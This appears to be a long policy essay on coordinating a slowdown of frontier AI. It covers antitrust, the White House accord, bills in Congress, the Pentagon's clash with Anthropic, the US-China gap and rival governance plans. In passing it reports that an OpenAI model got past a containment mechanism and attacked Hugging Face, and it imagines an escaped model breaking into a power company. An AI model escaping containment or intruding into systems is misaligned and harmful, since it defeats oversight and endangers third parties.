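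The argument for an antitrust exemption is that everyone bears the risk of a catastrophe, while courts in antitrust cases mainly consider effects on competition and customers. A slowdown might leave each subscriber slightly worse off and benefit billions of other people, but a court would have trouble counting that benefit. Enforcers can also pursue agreements that help the public. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to pollute less than federal rules allowed, and dropped the investigation some months later.

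An earlier case supports the other side. In 1969 the department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing for years to delay equipment that would reduce exhaust fumes. The companies, which had presented their cooperation as joint research on pollution, settled without admitting the charge. AI labs with an exemption could similarly agree to put off costly safeguards, or set limits that suit the leaders and hold back newcomers, which is the sort of thing Sacks suspected. Outsiders might not be able to tell for quite a while whether labs were slowing down for safety or for profit.

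The danger of abuse is more a reason to keep an exemption narrow than to reject it. Congress could restrict it to written limits that a public agency has approved and can cancel, exclude agreements on prices, and have it expire after a few years. A milder option already exists for joint research, where companies that register a project with the government face only single rather than triple damages if a court later finds against them. The Justice Department can also send companies a letter in advance saying that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but this would not stop subscribers from suing. Because the labs sell their models worldwide, competition authorities in Europe and elsewhere could still object to an agreement that American law allowed.

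## Governments, labs and the rivalry between the United States and China

Rival labs that agree on a slower pace risk an antitrust suit, but a government can set one pace for all of them. In 2026 the White House instead asked American labs for voluntary commitments, while members of Congress drafted binding rules. The US government had earlier tried to blacklist a lab for limiting how the military could use its models. Many opponents of a slowdown cited China as their reason.

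### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after the heads of four labs called for a slower pace, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and that day he ordered federal agencies to use it.) According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed, along with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

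1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

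The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord contains no penalties and no limit on pace. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a lab gained 1 by defecting while its rival cooperated. A moral promise outweighs that gain only if the lab's leaders value keeping their word at more than 1. A law with a fine of 5 and a 30% chance of detection would reduce every defector's expected payoff by 1.5, which is more than the gain, even if its leaders didn't care about their word.

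Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the six companies already had several of the controls in place and that these don't always work. For example, the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face attack had got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already offered more than the accord required. Both had said they would host embedded evaluators with employee-like access, whereas an outside auditor might visit once a year. The accord's main addition was the membership of Meta and Nvidia, whose heads had not been among the four who spoke out on 12 September.

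Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord's supporters disagreed about what it was for. Amodei called it "a start". David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and treated the matter as largely settled. If Congress had taken Sacks's view, the labs' promises could have weakened restraint by making a law look unnecessary. Two weeks earlier, the coalition of campaign groups had warned the Senate in a letter that voluntary transparency would fall short without binding federal standards (ARI).

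So far that danger hasn't materialised. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's new AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors, so the third layer at least has a deadline. Members of Congress have also written stronger bills since the accord than they did before it.

### Three bills in Congress

The campaign groups had asked for government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for the states to go further. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, also wanted a legal requirement. In Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, he called independent monitors inside AI companies a promising idea and wrote that only legislation could make every company accept them.

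The FRONTIER Act shows how quickly expectations rose. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Democratic support. It would have required audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with stricter rules for larger developers, and set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Lori Trahan, an original cosponsor, has since revised the bill so that it would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revised version.

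By December there were three serious proposals. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. The table compares them on the points that Hashim and colleagues single out.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
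| Who examines models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding force | No binding federal safety standards | No release without approval | Binding standards, and liability for harm to third parties |
| Limit on pace | No direct limit | No direct limit | Regulator can limit the growth of capabilities, or the inputs to development |

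A licence like the one in Schiff's MONITOR Act stops a lab from selling a dangerous model but not from training the next one. Hashim and colleagues think licensing would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests the administration is stricter in practice than the accord it signed. A later administration could drop the practice more easily than repeal a law.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses the race. Targeted News Service dates its draft text to 2 December. The regulator could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of human oversight. Together, these powers would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators would also test models before a lab used them internally, which matters because a model can speed up a lab's research for months before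 the public sees it. Companies would face civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

A lab that slowed down under such a rule would know that its American rivals had to slow down too. It also wouldn't need an agreement with them, so the antitrust problem would mostly disappear. But if a foreign rival keeps going, the design of the rule matters a great deal. In Gan's model, restricting the compute for capability research from the start halved the global risk, while slowing labs mainly near the most dangerous levels of capability increased it. The SAFE AI Act would apparently let the regulator impose either kind of restriction.

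Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest weakness is that most of it would not take effect until 18 months after passage. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but if Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the limits on pace would not begin until September 2028. That delay is as long as the whole dangerous period in Gan's scenario.

The bill also may not pass. It is the only bipartisan one of the three proposals, because one of its three sponsors, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump could still veto the bill.

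Labs also try to shape these laws, and they don't always ask for strict ones. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under present law. A month later Amodei published five principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic may have changed its position because of the criticism, or it may have written the first draft to attract Republican votes. Passing a modest law can do more good than trying and failing to pass an ambitious one, unless the modest law blocks a better one later.

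Enforcing even a good AI law takes skilled people. Chatham House, a London think tank, points out that governments mostly lack the computing power and technical staff to evaluate frontier models themselves. Britain committed £100 million over two years when it set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, while industry estimates put the big cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would have to understand frontier models, but the government can rarely afford to hire the people who build them.

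### A lab that refused the Pentagon

Governments are also customers, and one as large as the US military can make it expensive for a lab to limit how its models are used. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic ruled out using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for contracts that allowed any lawful use. He later gave Anthropic until 27 February to drop its limits, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

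Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The label threatened much more than one contract, because it would stop other military suppliers from using Claude in their work for the department.

Musk's company had already accepted the department's terms. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. Sam Altman said it contained the same two limits and that the government shouldn't blacklist Anthropic. Critics replied that the wording relied too much on existing law. OpenAI tightened the part about surveillance a few days later, and Altman admitted the rushed deal had looked opportunistic. In April, Google reportedly agreed to classified work on terms that also allowed any lawful purpose.

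Many employees saw this as a collective action problem. Shortly before the deadline, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged both companies to keep the same limits as Anthropic. They wrote that the department was exploiting each company's fear that the other would give in, and that this could only work while nobody knew the others' positions. OpenAI's head of robotics hardware resigned over the deal, and more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported Anthropic in court. The protests may have led OpenAI to tighten its wording, but both companies still took the work.

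Punishing one lab also makes restraint riskier for the others. In the earlier assurance game, a lab had to be more than 75% sure that its rival would hold back before it did so itself. If the government lowers the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to −4, the lab has to be more than 87.5% sure.

Anthropic did get some reward from the public. The day after the deadline, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

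Anthropic has had mixed results in court. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's designation. She found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and noted that the department could have just stopped using Claude. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a different law while the challenge to it went on. Both rulings were preliminary, so neither settled whether the government may blacklist a supplier over its safety limits.

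The department had a serious argument, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and officers don't want to ask a supplier for permission during an operation. But this is a reason to buy from someone else, not to damage the supplier's other business. Nobody was asking Anthropic to work faster, but a lab that considers holding back a model the military wants must now consider that it might face a similar response.

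### How far behind China is

Chinese labs are close behind American ones by some measures and far behind by others. The gap in general ability is small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, used scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis to compare closed models with *open-weight* models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download and run. He estimated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale.

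The research group Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity, where open-weight models were six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

The difference in computing capacity is much greater. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The estimate covers only these two sites, so it doesn't measure the gap between the countries. Chatham House puts total Chinese investment in AI at $98 billion for 2025, compared with the $110 billion it reports for private investment in the United States.

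A gap of three months means that the Chinese model scores about as well as the best American ones did three months earlier, not that American labs could pause for three months and still be ahead. The lead could be longer if Chinese labs depend heavily on copying, as the follower does in Gan's scenario. American labs also have stronger unreleased models, so the real gap is bigger than the public one unless Chinese labs are holding back equally strong models. But the lead will shrink if AI starts to speed up Chinese research as much as it has sped up Anthropic's.

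### Copying and open weights

Chinese labs may have stayed close to US labs despite their lack of computing power partly through *distillation*, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale".

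Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. It's hard to tell how much it has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026).

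If the American official is right, the rivalry with China, usually given as a reason for American labs to hurry, is partly a reason to release models more slowly. American labs that release each new model quickly give their Chinese rivals more to copy. A lab that holds back a finished model for three months of tests also keeps those rivals from copying it during that time, so it may lose little of its lead over them. It could still fall behind American rivals, which don't need to copy.

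Open weights are a different form of leakage because they can shift customers as well as knowledge. According to The Record, a November report by the Republican chairs of two House committees found that American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap and easy to customise. If American labs slowed down or raised their prices to pay for safety work, more customers might switch. Nobody can recall weights after their release, and users can remove many safeguards with further training.

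The committee chairs recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, a measure that resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. They also wanted more American open-weight models, which would reduce American dependence on China, but Chinese labs could download those models too.

### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. These controls should lengthen the American lead by slowing China's research. They cost American labs almost nothing but cost Nvidia a great deal, so the six companies that signed the White House accord don't all want the same policy towards China.

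Washington has not applied its chip export controls consistently. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it has repeatedly loosened them, for instance by letting Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed it was in a race for world dominance would be unlikely to let its rival buy such chips. Some chips may also reach China illegally. In early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of chips through the company Megaspeed. According to Hashim and colleagues, he said he had not known of any diversion.

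Chinese companies are also developing substitutes. TechNode reported that DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models. Running a model is easier than training one, but DeepSeek's statement still suggests that the controls will lose some of their effect over time.

A longer lead would let American labs slow down more safely, but they could just as well use it to get further ahead. Amodei wants the United States to keep the controls while also seeking agreement with China on safety. These aims partly conflict, since Chinese leaders may reasonably ask why they should help a country that is trying to hold theirs back. But the controls could also give Beijing a reason to negotiate if Washington were willing to relax them in return for concessions.

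### Signs of restraint in China

Chinese officials and labs limit what their models may do but show little sign of limiting how fast they develop them. Since 2023 companies have had to register public chatbots with the authorities and assess their security, largely because the government wants to control political content. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments, such as testing their models for dangers before release.

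Moonshot traded some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's capability for safety. The Next Web reported that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That was still far above the previous model's 33%. Moonshot also published the weights, so others could try to restore the missing skills.

Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They find neither the secrecy nor the tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. Some Chinese labs even publish the weights of their best models. But this evidence covers only what China does in public, and a secret programme could exist alongside open companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, also said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence.

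The clearest joint step so far came during a Chinese state visit in September 2026, when the White House announced steps towards a hotline on which the two countries could report AI incidents to each other. Amodei applauded this. If an escaped American model broke into a Chinese power company, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack without a warning. Rendall and colleagues think that the risk of miscalculation could be especially great in a crisis, when leaders have to decide quickly. They also argue that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to turn into war.

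A hotline can't support a pause, because it wouldn't show either government how fast the other was developing AI. It also fails if one side doesn't answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Still, to set one up, officials on both sides would have to agree on what counts as an incident and who reports it, and a more ambitious agreement would need some of the same groundwork.

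### "China will not stop"

Opponents of a slowdown often argue that American restraint is pointless because China will keep going anyway. The strongest form of the argument starts from the small gap between American and Chinese model scores. If the United States stopped for a year, Chinese labs could well take the lead, and their models would spread around the world with whatever safeguards those labs chose. An enforceable agreement might prevent this, but Chatham House considers one politically untenable at present. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes, and the United States sees no reason to accept international limits on an industry it could regulate at home.

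A lead might also help with safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard so that it could "cash in" part of its lead at the most dangerous moment and use the time to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes Washington would use its lead this way, and that China would watch it happen without starting a war. They also point out that a country gains nothing by reaching superintelligence first if it loses control of it.

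There is also a strong case for treating the claim as lobbying. Rendall and colleagues quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would gain from lighter rules. In August Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats. A well-known example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, since the United States turned out to be well ahead of the Soviet Union.

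Governments can also make this argument without citing China, since any country can say that it must catch up with its rivals or stay ahead of them. According to Chatham House, France and Germany successfully pressed for weaker rules on large models in the European Union's AI Act because they were worried about competitiveness.

Some people who make the claim sincerely believe it, and a claim can be both convenient and true. It is more useful to ask which policy they are using it against. Suppose outside audits slowed American labs by 2%, or about a week a year. If the labs led by only three months and their rival didn't slow down, they would still take more than twelve years to lose that lead, whereas a six-month halt could lose it in three months.

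| Policy in the United States | Likely delay for labs | How much Chinese progress counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | None | Not at all |
| Outside audits and incident reports | Days or weeks a year | Very little |
| Longer tests before release | Weeks or months for each release | Somewhat, but copiers have to wait too |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | Months or more | A lot, depending on the lead |
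| Halt of a year or more | At least a year | Very heavily, unless China joins |

So the claim describes a real limit on how long the United States can slow down by itself. Someone who uses it to oppose audits or whistleblower protection is probably making a lobbying argument, even if they believe it. Amodei accepts that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, but he still wants a slower pace.

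Countries other than China might also carry on. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Most were probably far from the frontier, but more of them could matter as methods improve and hardware gets cheaper. An agreement with China would gain time but not solve the problem permanently.

Many people who say that China will not stop don't say whether that depends on what the United States does. China might race whatever the United States did, which would make the situation a deadlock, or it might race only because it expected the United States to. Rendall and colleagues think that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race, and that China may feel forced into one if Americans keep insisting that it has begun. In that case, repeating the claim could help make it true. The behavior of Chinese labs while American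 labs are speeding up can't show which explanation is right. A public American offer to accept a limit if China accepted the same one, with inspections that both could tolerate, would be a much better test.

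## Which level to tackle first: the main proposals

Even people who agree that AI is moving too fast disagree about whether the United States should make China an offer like that now or slow down its own labs first. Others oppose any coordinated slowdown. Each position depends on a guess about how a change at one level would affect the other levels.

### Labs, then democracies, then the world

Dario Amodei's plan of September 2026 starts with the labs:

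1. Each frontier lab gives embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible.

Amodei writes that the steps need not come strictly in this order. But he calls evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, so the first step should make the second more credible. Fudenberg and Koh's model offers some support for this, since its firms can pace themselves without a government if racing is dangerous enough. Evaluators help less with the third step, because an evaluator based at Anthropic can't tell the American government what a lab in Hangzhou is doing.

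China also limits what the second step can achieve. In a passage that Bauschard (2026) criticizes in *The Race to What?*, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead, take risks that American labs avoid, and become able to "militarily dominate democracies".

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate of that lead as four to eight months. Suppose it is six, and Chinese labs keep up the pace that American labs used to set. If the Americans stop completely, they use up the lead in six months. If they work at half speed, it lasts twelve, but they still end up only six months behind their old schedule. The lead therefore limits the total delay, however the labs spread it out. The AI Futures Project thinks a rival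 would need about a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped, and even that barely reaches the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain.

Slowing American labs might lengthen their lead. *America First*, a Substack essay, suggests that it would probably slow open models from the rest of the world too, but calls this speculation.

In November Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation:

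1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, test the models.
3. Every frontier lab has to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A significantly more capable model may not help to improve later ones until a waiting period is over, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days.
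5. The law paces the frontier, so that safety work can keep up with capabilities.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants the government to be able to block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Amodei also wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

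Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports the first three principles but thinks the plan is far too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risks very small will take many years of slower development, and that America's lead is much shorter than that. By his group's model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, assuming the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic's 14-day version, if kept in place throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. The company's six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. All of these figures are middle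 values from wide ranges.

Amodei answers that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he expects even a short delay to help a lot. Neither side has shown how long alignment will take, though the order of the steps depends on it. The American lead might be just long enough if alignment takes one more year, but no domestic plan will be enough if it takes ten.

Bauschard instead objects that Amodei never specifies what kind of lead he means. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China has AI running in more factories, and a higher benchmark score doesn't give a country the ability to build drones. To judge how far it could safely slow down, a lab would need to know what China could do to the United States and for how long. It can't work that out from the number of months between model releases.

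### National law first

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the companies shouldn't set the pace of AI development. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's IPO. On this view, labs will do what is profitable unless regulation changes what is profitable. Restraint among labs therefore can't come first, because they will abandon it as soon as it becomes expensive unless the state penalizes them for doing so.

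Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluator. Amodei compares evaluators to bank supervisors, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Pay is another problem. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earn that much from the industry's own backers are hardly independent, while those who earn a fifth of it, $80,000, will eventually apply for jobs at the lab they evaluate. Karpf expects something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts before the company collapsed. METR took no money from Anthropic for its autumn study, so the lab did not pay for the verdict, but evaluators still have an incentive to seek better-paid jobs there.

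This argument holds only if the government wants restraint. In 2026 the government that could have made evaluators compulsory was trying to blacklist Anthropic for restricting military uses of its models. A national law also does not bind labs in other countries, and in Gan's two-country scenario some rules for the leading country's labs increased the danger to the world. Karpf partly answers the first problem by citing Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies to account. That would not require a new law, but the commissioners would have to change their minds or be replaced.

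Karpf also overstates how far apart he and Amodei are. The September essay already called on governments to require evaluators at every frontier lab, and the November principles would let the government stop a model. They now disagree mostly about who writes the rules. Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic will revise them if they get in its way.

*Who Can Say No?* shares Karpf's view that a lab can't be the only judge of its own safety, but it puts law last. It describes three rungs:

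- **Publication.** A lab names the people who can stop a model, records who made each important decision and who objected beforehand, and publishes how long it takes to build a system and how long to check it.
- **Contract.** An outsider gets the power to stop a decision, and somebody has to sign it off.
- **Law.** The state makes these arrangements permanent.

For now, the proposal would require only disclosure. A lab that built a model in 70 days and needed 90 to check it would have to publish both numbers, but it wouldn't have to slow down or reveal how the model worked. Going first would therefore carry little disadvantage, which is how the proposal gets around the collective action problem. The argument is that a small rule, once in place, creates pressure for stronger ones.

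The evidence for that claim is a collection of fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to the cord that lets a Toyota worker stop the assembly line. Almost all of them began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. But the collection includes only rules that caught on, and there may be many more that one party adopted alone and later dropped. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, also shows that a first step can remain the only one for years. *Who Can Say No?* concedes that a published record which can't change anything is "decoration", but argues that a small step now is worth more than a complete scheme later because the debate has been stalling over details.

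### An agreement with China first

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* reverses Amodei's order and recommends starting with an international deal, which it calls Plan A. The group doesn't expect the leading lab to have much of a lead or to slow down by itself. In its scenario, Washington and Beijing make the deal in 2029, stop raising capabilities in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and start again in 2040. The group argues that fear of China prevents Washington from controlling its labs, and that removing this fear would make domestic rules possible.

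*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the deal could work without trust. Only a few companies can design or make advanced chips, so the two governments could jointly control where new ones go. They would expect to find 98.5% of existing chips by checking sales records and big data centres' electricity use. All of these chips would move to data centres that the other side can audit. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop. Both countries would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, and labs would publish their research but not their models' weights.

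China might accept because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States would give up its lead, and the plan predicts strong opposition from American AI companies.

The missing 1.5% could be enough to train a frontier model. If China had a million advanced chips, it could hide 15,000, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the number needed at 10,000 or 100,000. A secret project could also use the methods in everyone else's published research. The AI Futures Project still calculates that a hidden programme would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, and partly for that reason it wants to finish well before then. It also expects any deal to decay. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. It therefore prefers Plan A to a complete halt, known as Plan S,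 which it thinks could plausibly collapse within a decade or so.

Plan A asks for a five-year pause, but in Gan's main example the two countries could support one for only 18.9 months, or less than 32 months if monitoring cost half as much. Plan A's defenders can point out that a pause becomes unsustainable in Gan's model because a cheat has more and more hardware to use, whereas Plan A would send new chips only to audited sites. Those sites would also be within the rival's reach. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, China's new data centres would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so that each country would destroy its own machines rather than let the other seize them. One of the plan's authors admits that if this arrangement failed, the hardware built during the deal would make the next race faster.

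The more immediate objection is that no such deal is in sight. Amodei thinks the stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely, and he considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland would have the United States pause as soon as possible anyway, partly to show Beijing that it is serious. He would have it resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, suggested a much less demanding test, in which American officials would raise pacing directly at their September dialogue with China without expecting a treaty. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), adds that it is hard to invite a government to negotiate while calling it a "grave danger".

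Barnett, who works at the research institute MIRI, gives a reason to start at the international level before any government is ready to sign an agreement. Governments may later lose the ability to restrain AI. A dangerous model may take 100,000 chips to train, but a handful can run it, and nobody can prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between three and sixty each year. At the lower rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take only eight chips after about eight and a half years, and at the higher rate after a little over two. Tracking chips now would cost relatively little and would keep the option of restraint open, even for a government that doesn't yet want a slowdown.

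### Many partial efforts at once

A supporter of polycentric governance wouldn't choose a first level. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* argues that lasting arrangements often start locally and grow through overlapping coalitions as their members come to trust each other. Even with a partial agreement, the willing members know what to expect from each other in a crisis. If this view is right, more labs and countries will take part over time, and small agreements will make bigger ones easier. It would be less plausible if the same few members kept signing new documents, or if firms filed impressive plans that they couldn't or didn't intend to carry out, a danger the paper acknowledges.

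The evidence from water, forests and climate partly supports the view, but in those cases a holdout did limited damage. With AI, one lab not bound by the rules may be enough to cause a disaster. The risk is greater because models can be copied, as Barnett notes, so a single dangerous model can end up in many places.

How bad this is depends on whether restraint by some labs reduces the total risk or only shifts it to others. Suppose each of five labs has an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, for a total risk of 18.5%. If four of them halve their risk and the fifth carries on as before, the total falls to 11.5%, a worthwhile reduction. But if the fifth lab gains customers and researchers, gets further ahead and triples its risk to 12%, the total is 18.8%, slightly higher than if no lab had held back. And if any lab that passes a certain level of capability is almost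 sure to cause a disaster, restraint by the other four only delays it.

Supporters of a polycentric approach could reply that time is useful and that every other plan also has to start without some of the actors. That is fair, although Plan A at least includes a way to deal with the missing actors.

### No coordinated slowdown

In September, David Sacks dared the labs to slow down on their own or admit that they were seeking regulatory capture. Critics had already said much the same about the employees' statement in July, as The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) recorded.

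Daring a lab to stop alone doesn't show whether its support for regulation is sincere. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab that prefers joint restraint will refuse to stop alone, and so will a lab that wants to hinder its competitors. The rules a lab asks for are better evidence of its motives. It would be odd for a company seeking protection from competition to ask for rules that keep companies liable and let states pass stricter laws. Asking for compulsory audits and licensed testers would be less odd, because a large lab can afford them more easily than a new one.

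Others worry mainly about China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump on the importance of winning. The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) argues that success depends on how fast a country innovates and gets the rest of the world to adopt its systems. It expects heavy-handed interventions to backfire, including ones meant to hold China back, so it also disagrees with Amodei about how to preserve a lead. On the question of levels, these critics claim that when labs at home hold back, their country directly loses ground to rival states.

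That assumes the winner will control what it builds. Bauschard notes that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but treats the same systems as obedient weapons when he discusses China. The objection is stronger against people who want to go faster. Their best reply is that a country which slows down still faces the same dangerous technology, built by somebody it trusts less. That reply is weaker if much of the danger comes from the speed itself.

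A milder argument against coordination is that competition spreads safety without it. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top" and applies it both to published safety techniques and to practices that attract recruits. If it worked well enough, nobody would need an agreement. Mowshowitz objects that a lab that stays in front to set an example pulls its rivals into the race for superintelligence as well as the race for safety. He adds that job candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the companies they turn down about what recruits value. Amodei still calls the effect powerful, but he no longer thinks it is sufficient and now wants a speed limit too.

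### Where the positions differ

People disagree more about whether the lead is long enough than about its size. Sebastian Raschka's comparison put the best open-weight model three months behind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's average of seven months for Chinese models since 2023, and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the lead at "several months or more". A lead of this size would not give Lifland the years he wants.

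| Position | Is the lead long enough? | Will rivals reciprocate? | Can anyone verify compliance? | Does partial restraint lower risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs first (Amodei) | Yes, for reasonable precautions | Democratic labs can, with government help; China only to a limited extent | Yes inside labs, through evaluators; much harder abroad | Yes, up to the length of the lead |
| National law first (Karpf) | Less important than who sets the pace | Labs will if penalties force them | Only with the state behind the inspectors | Yes, if it is compulsory |
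| Agreement with China first (AI Futures Project) | No, safety needs many years | China may, because it is behind | Yes for nearly all chips, after a year or two of work | Somewhat, but far too little |
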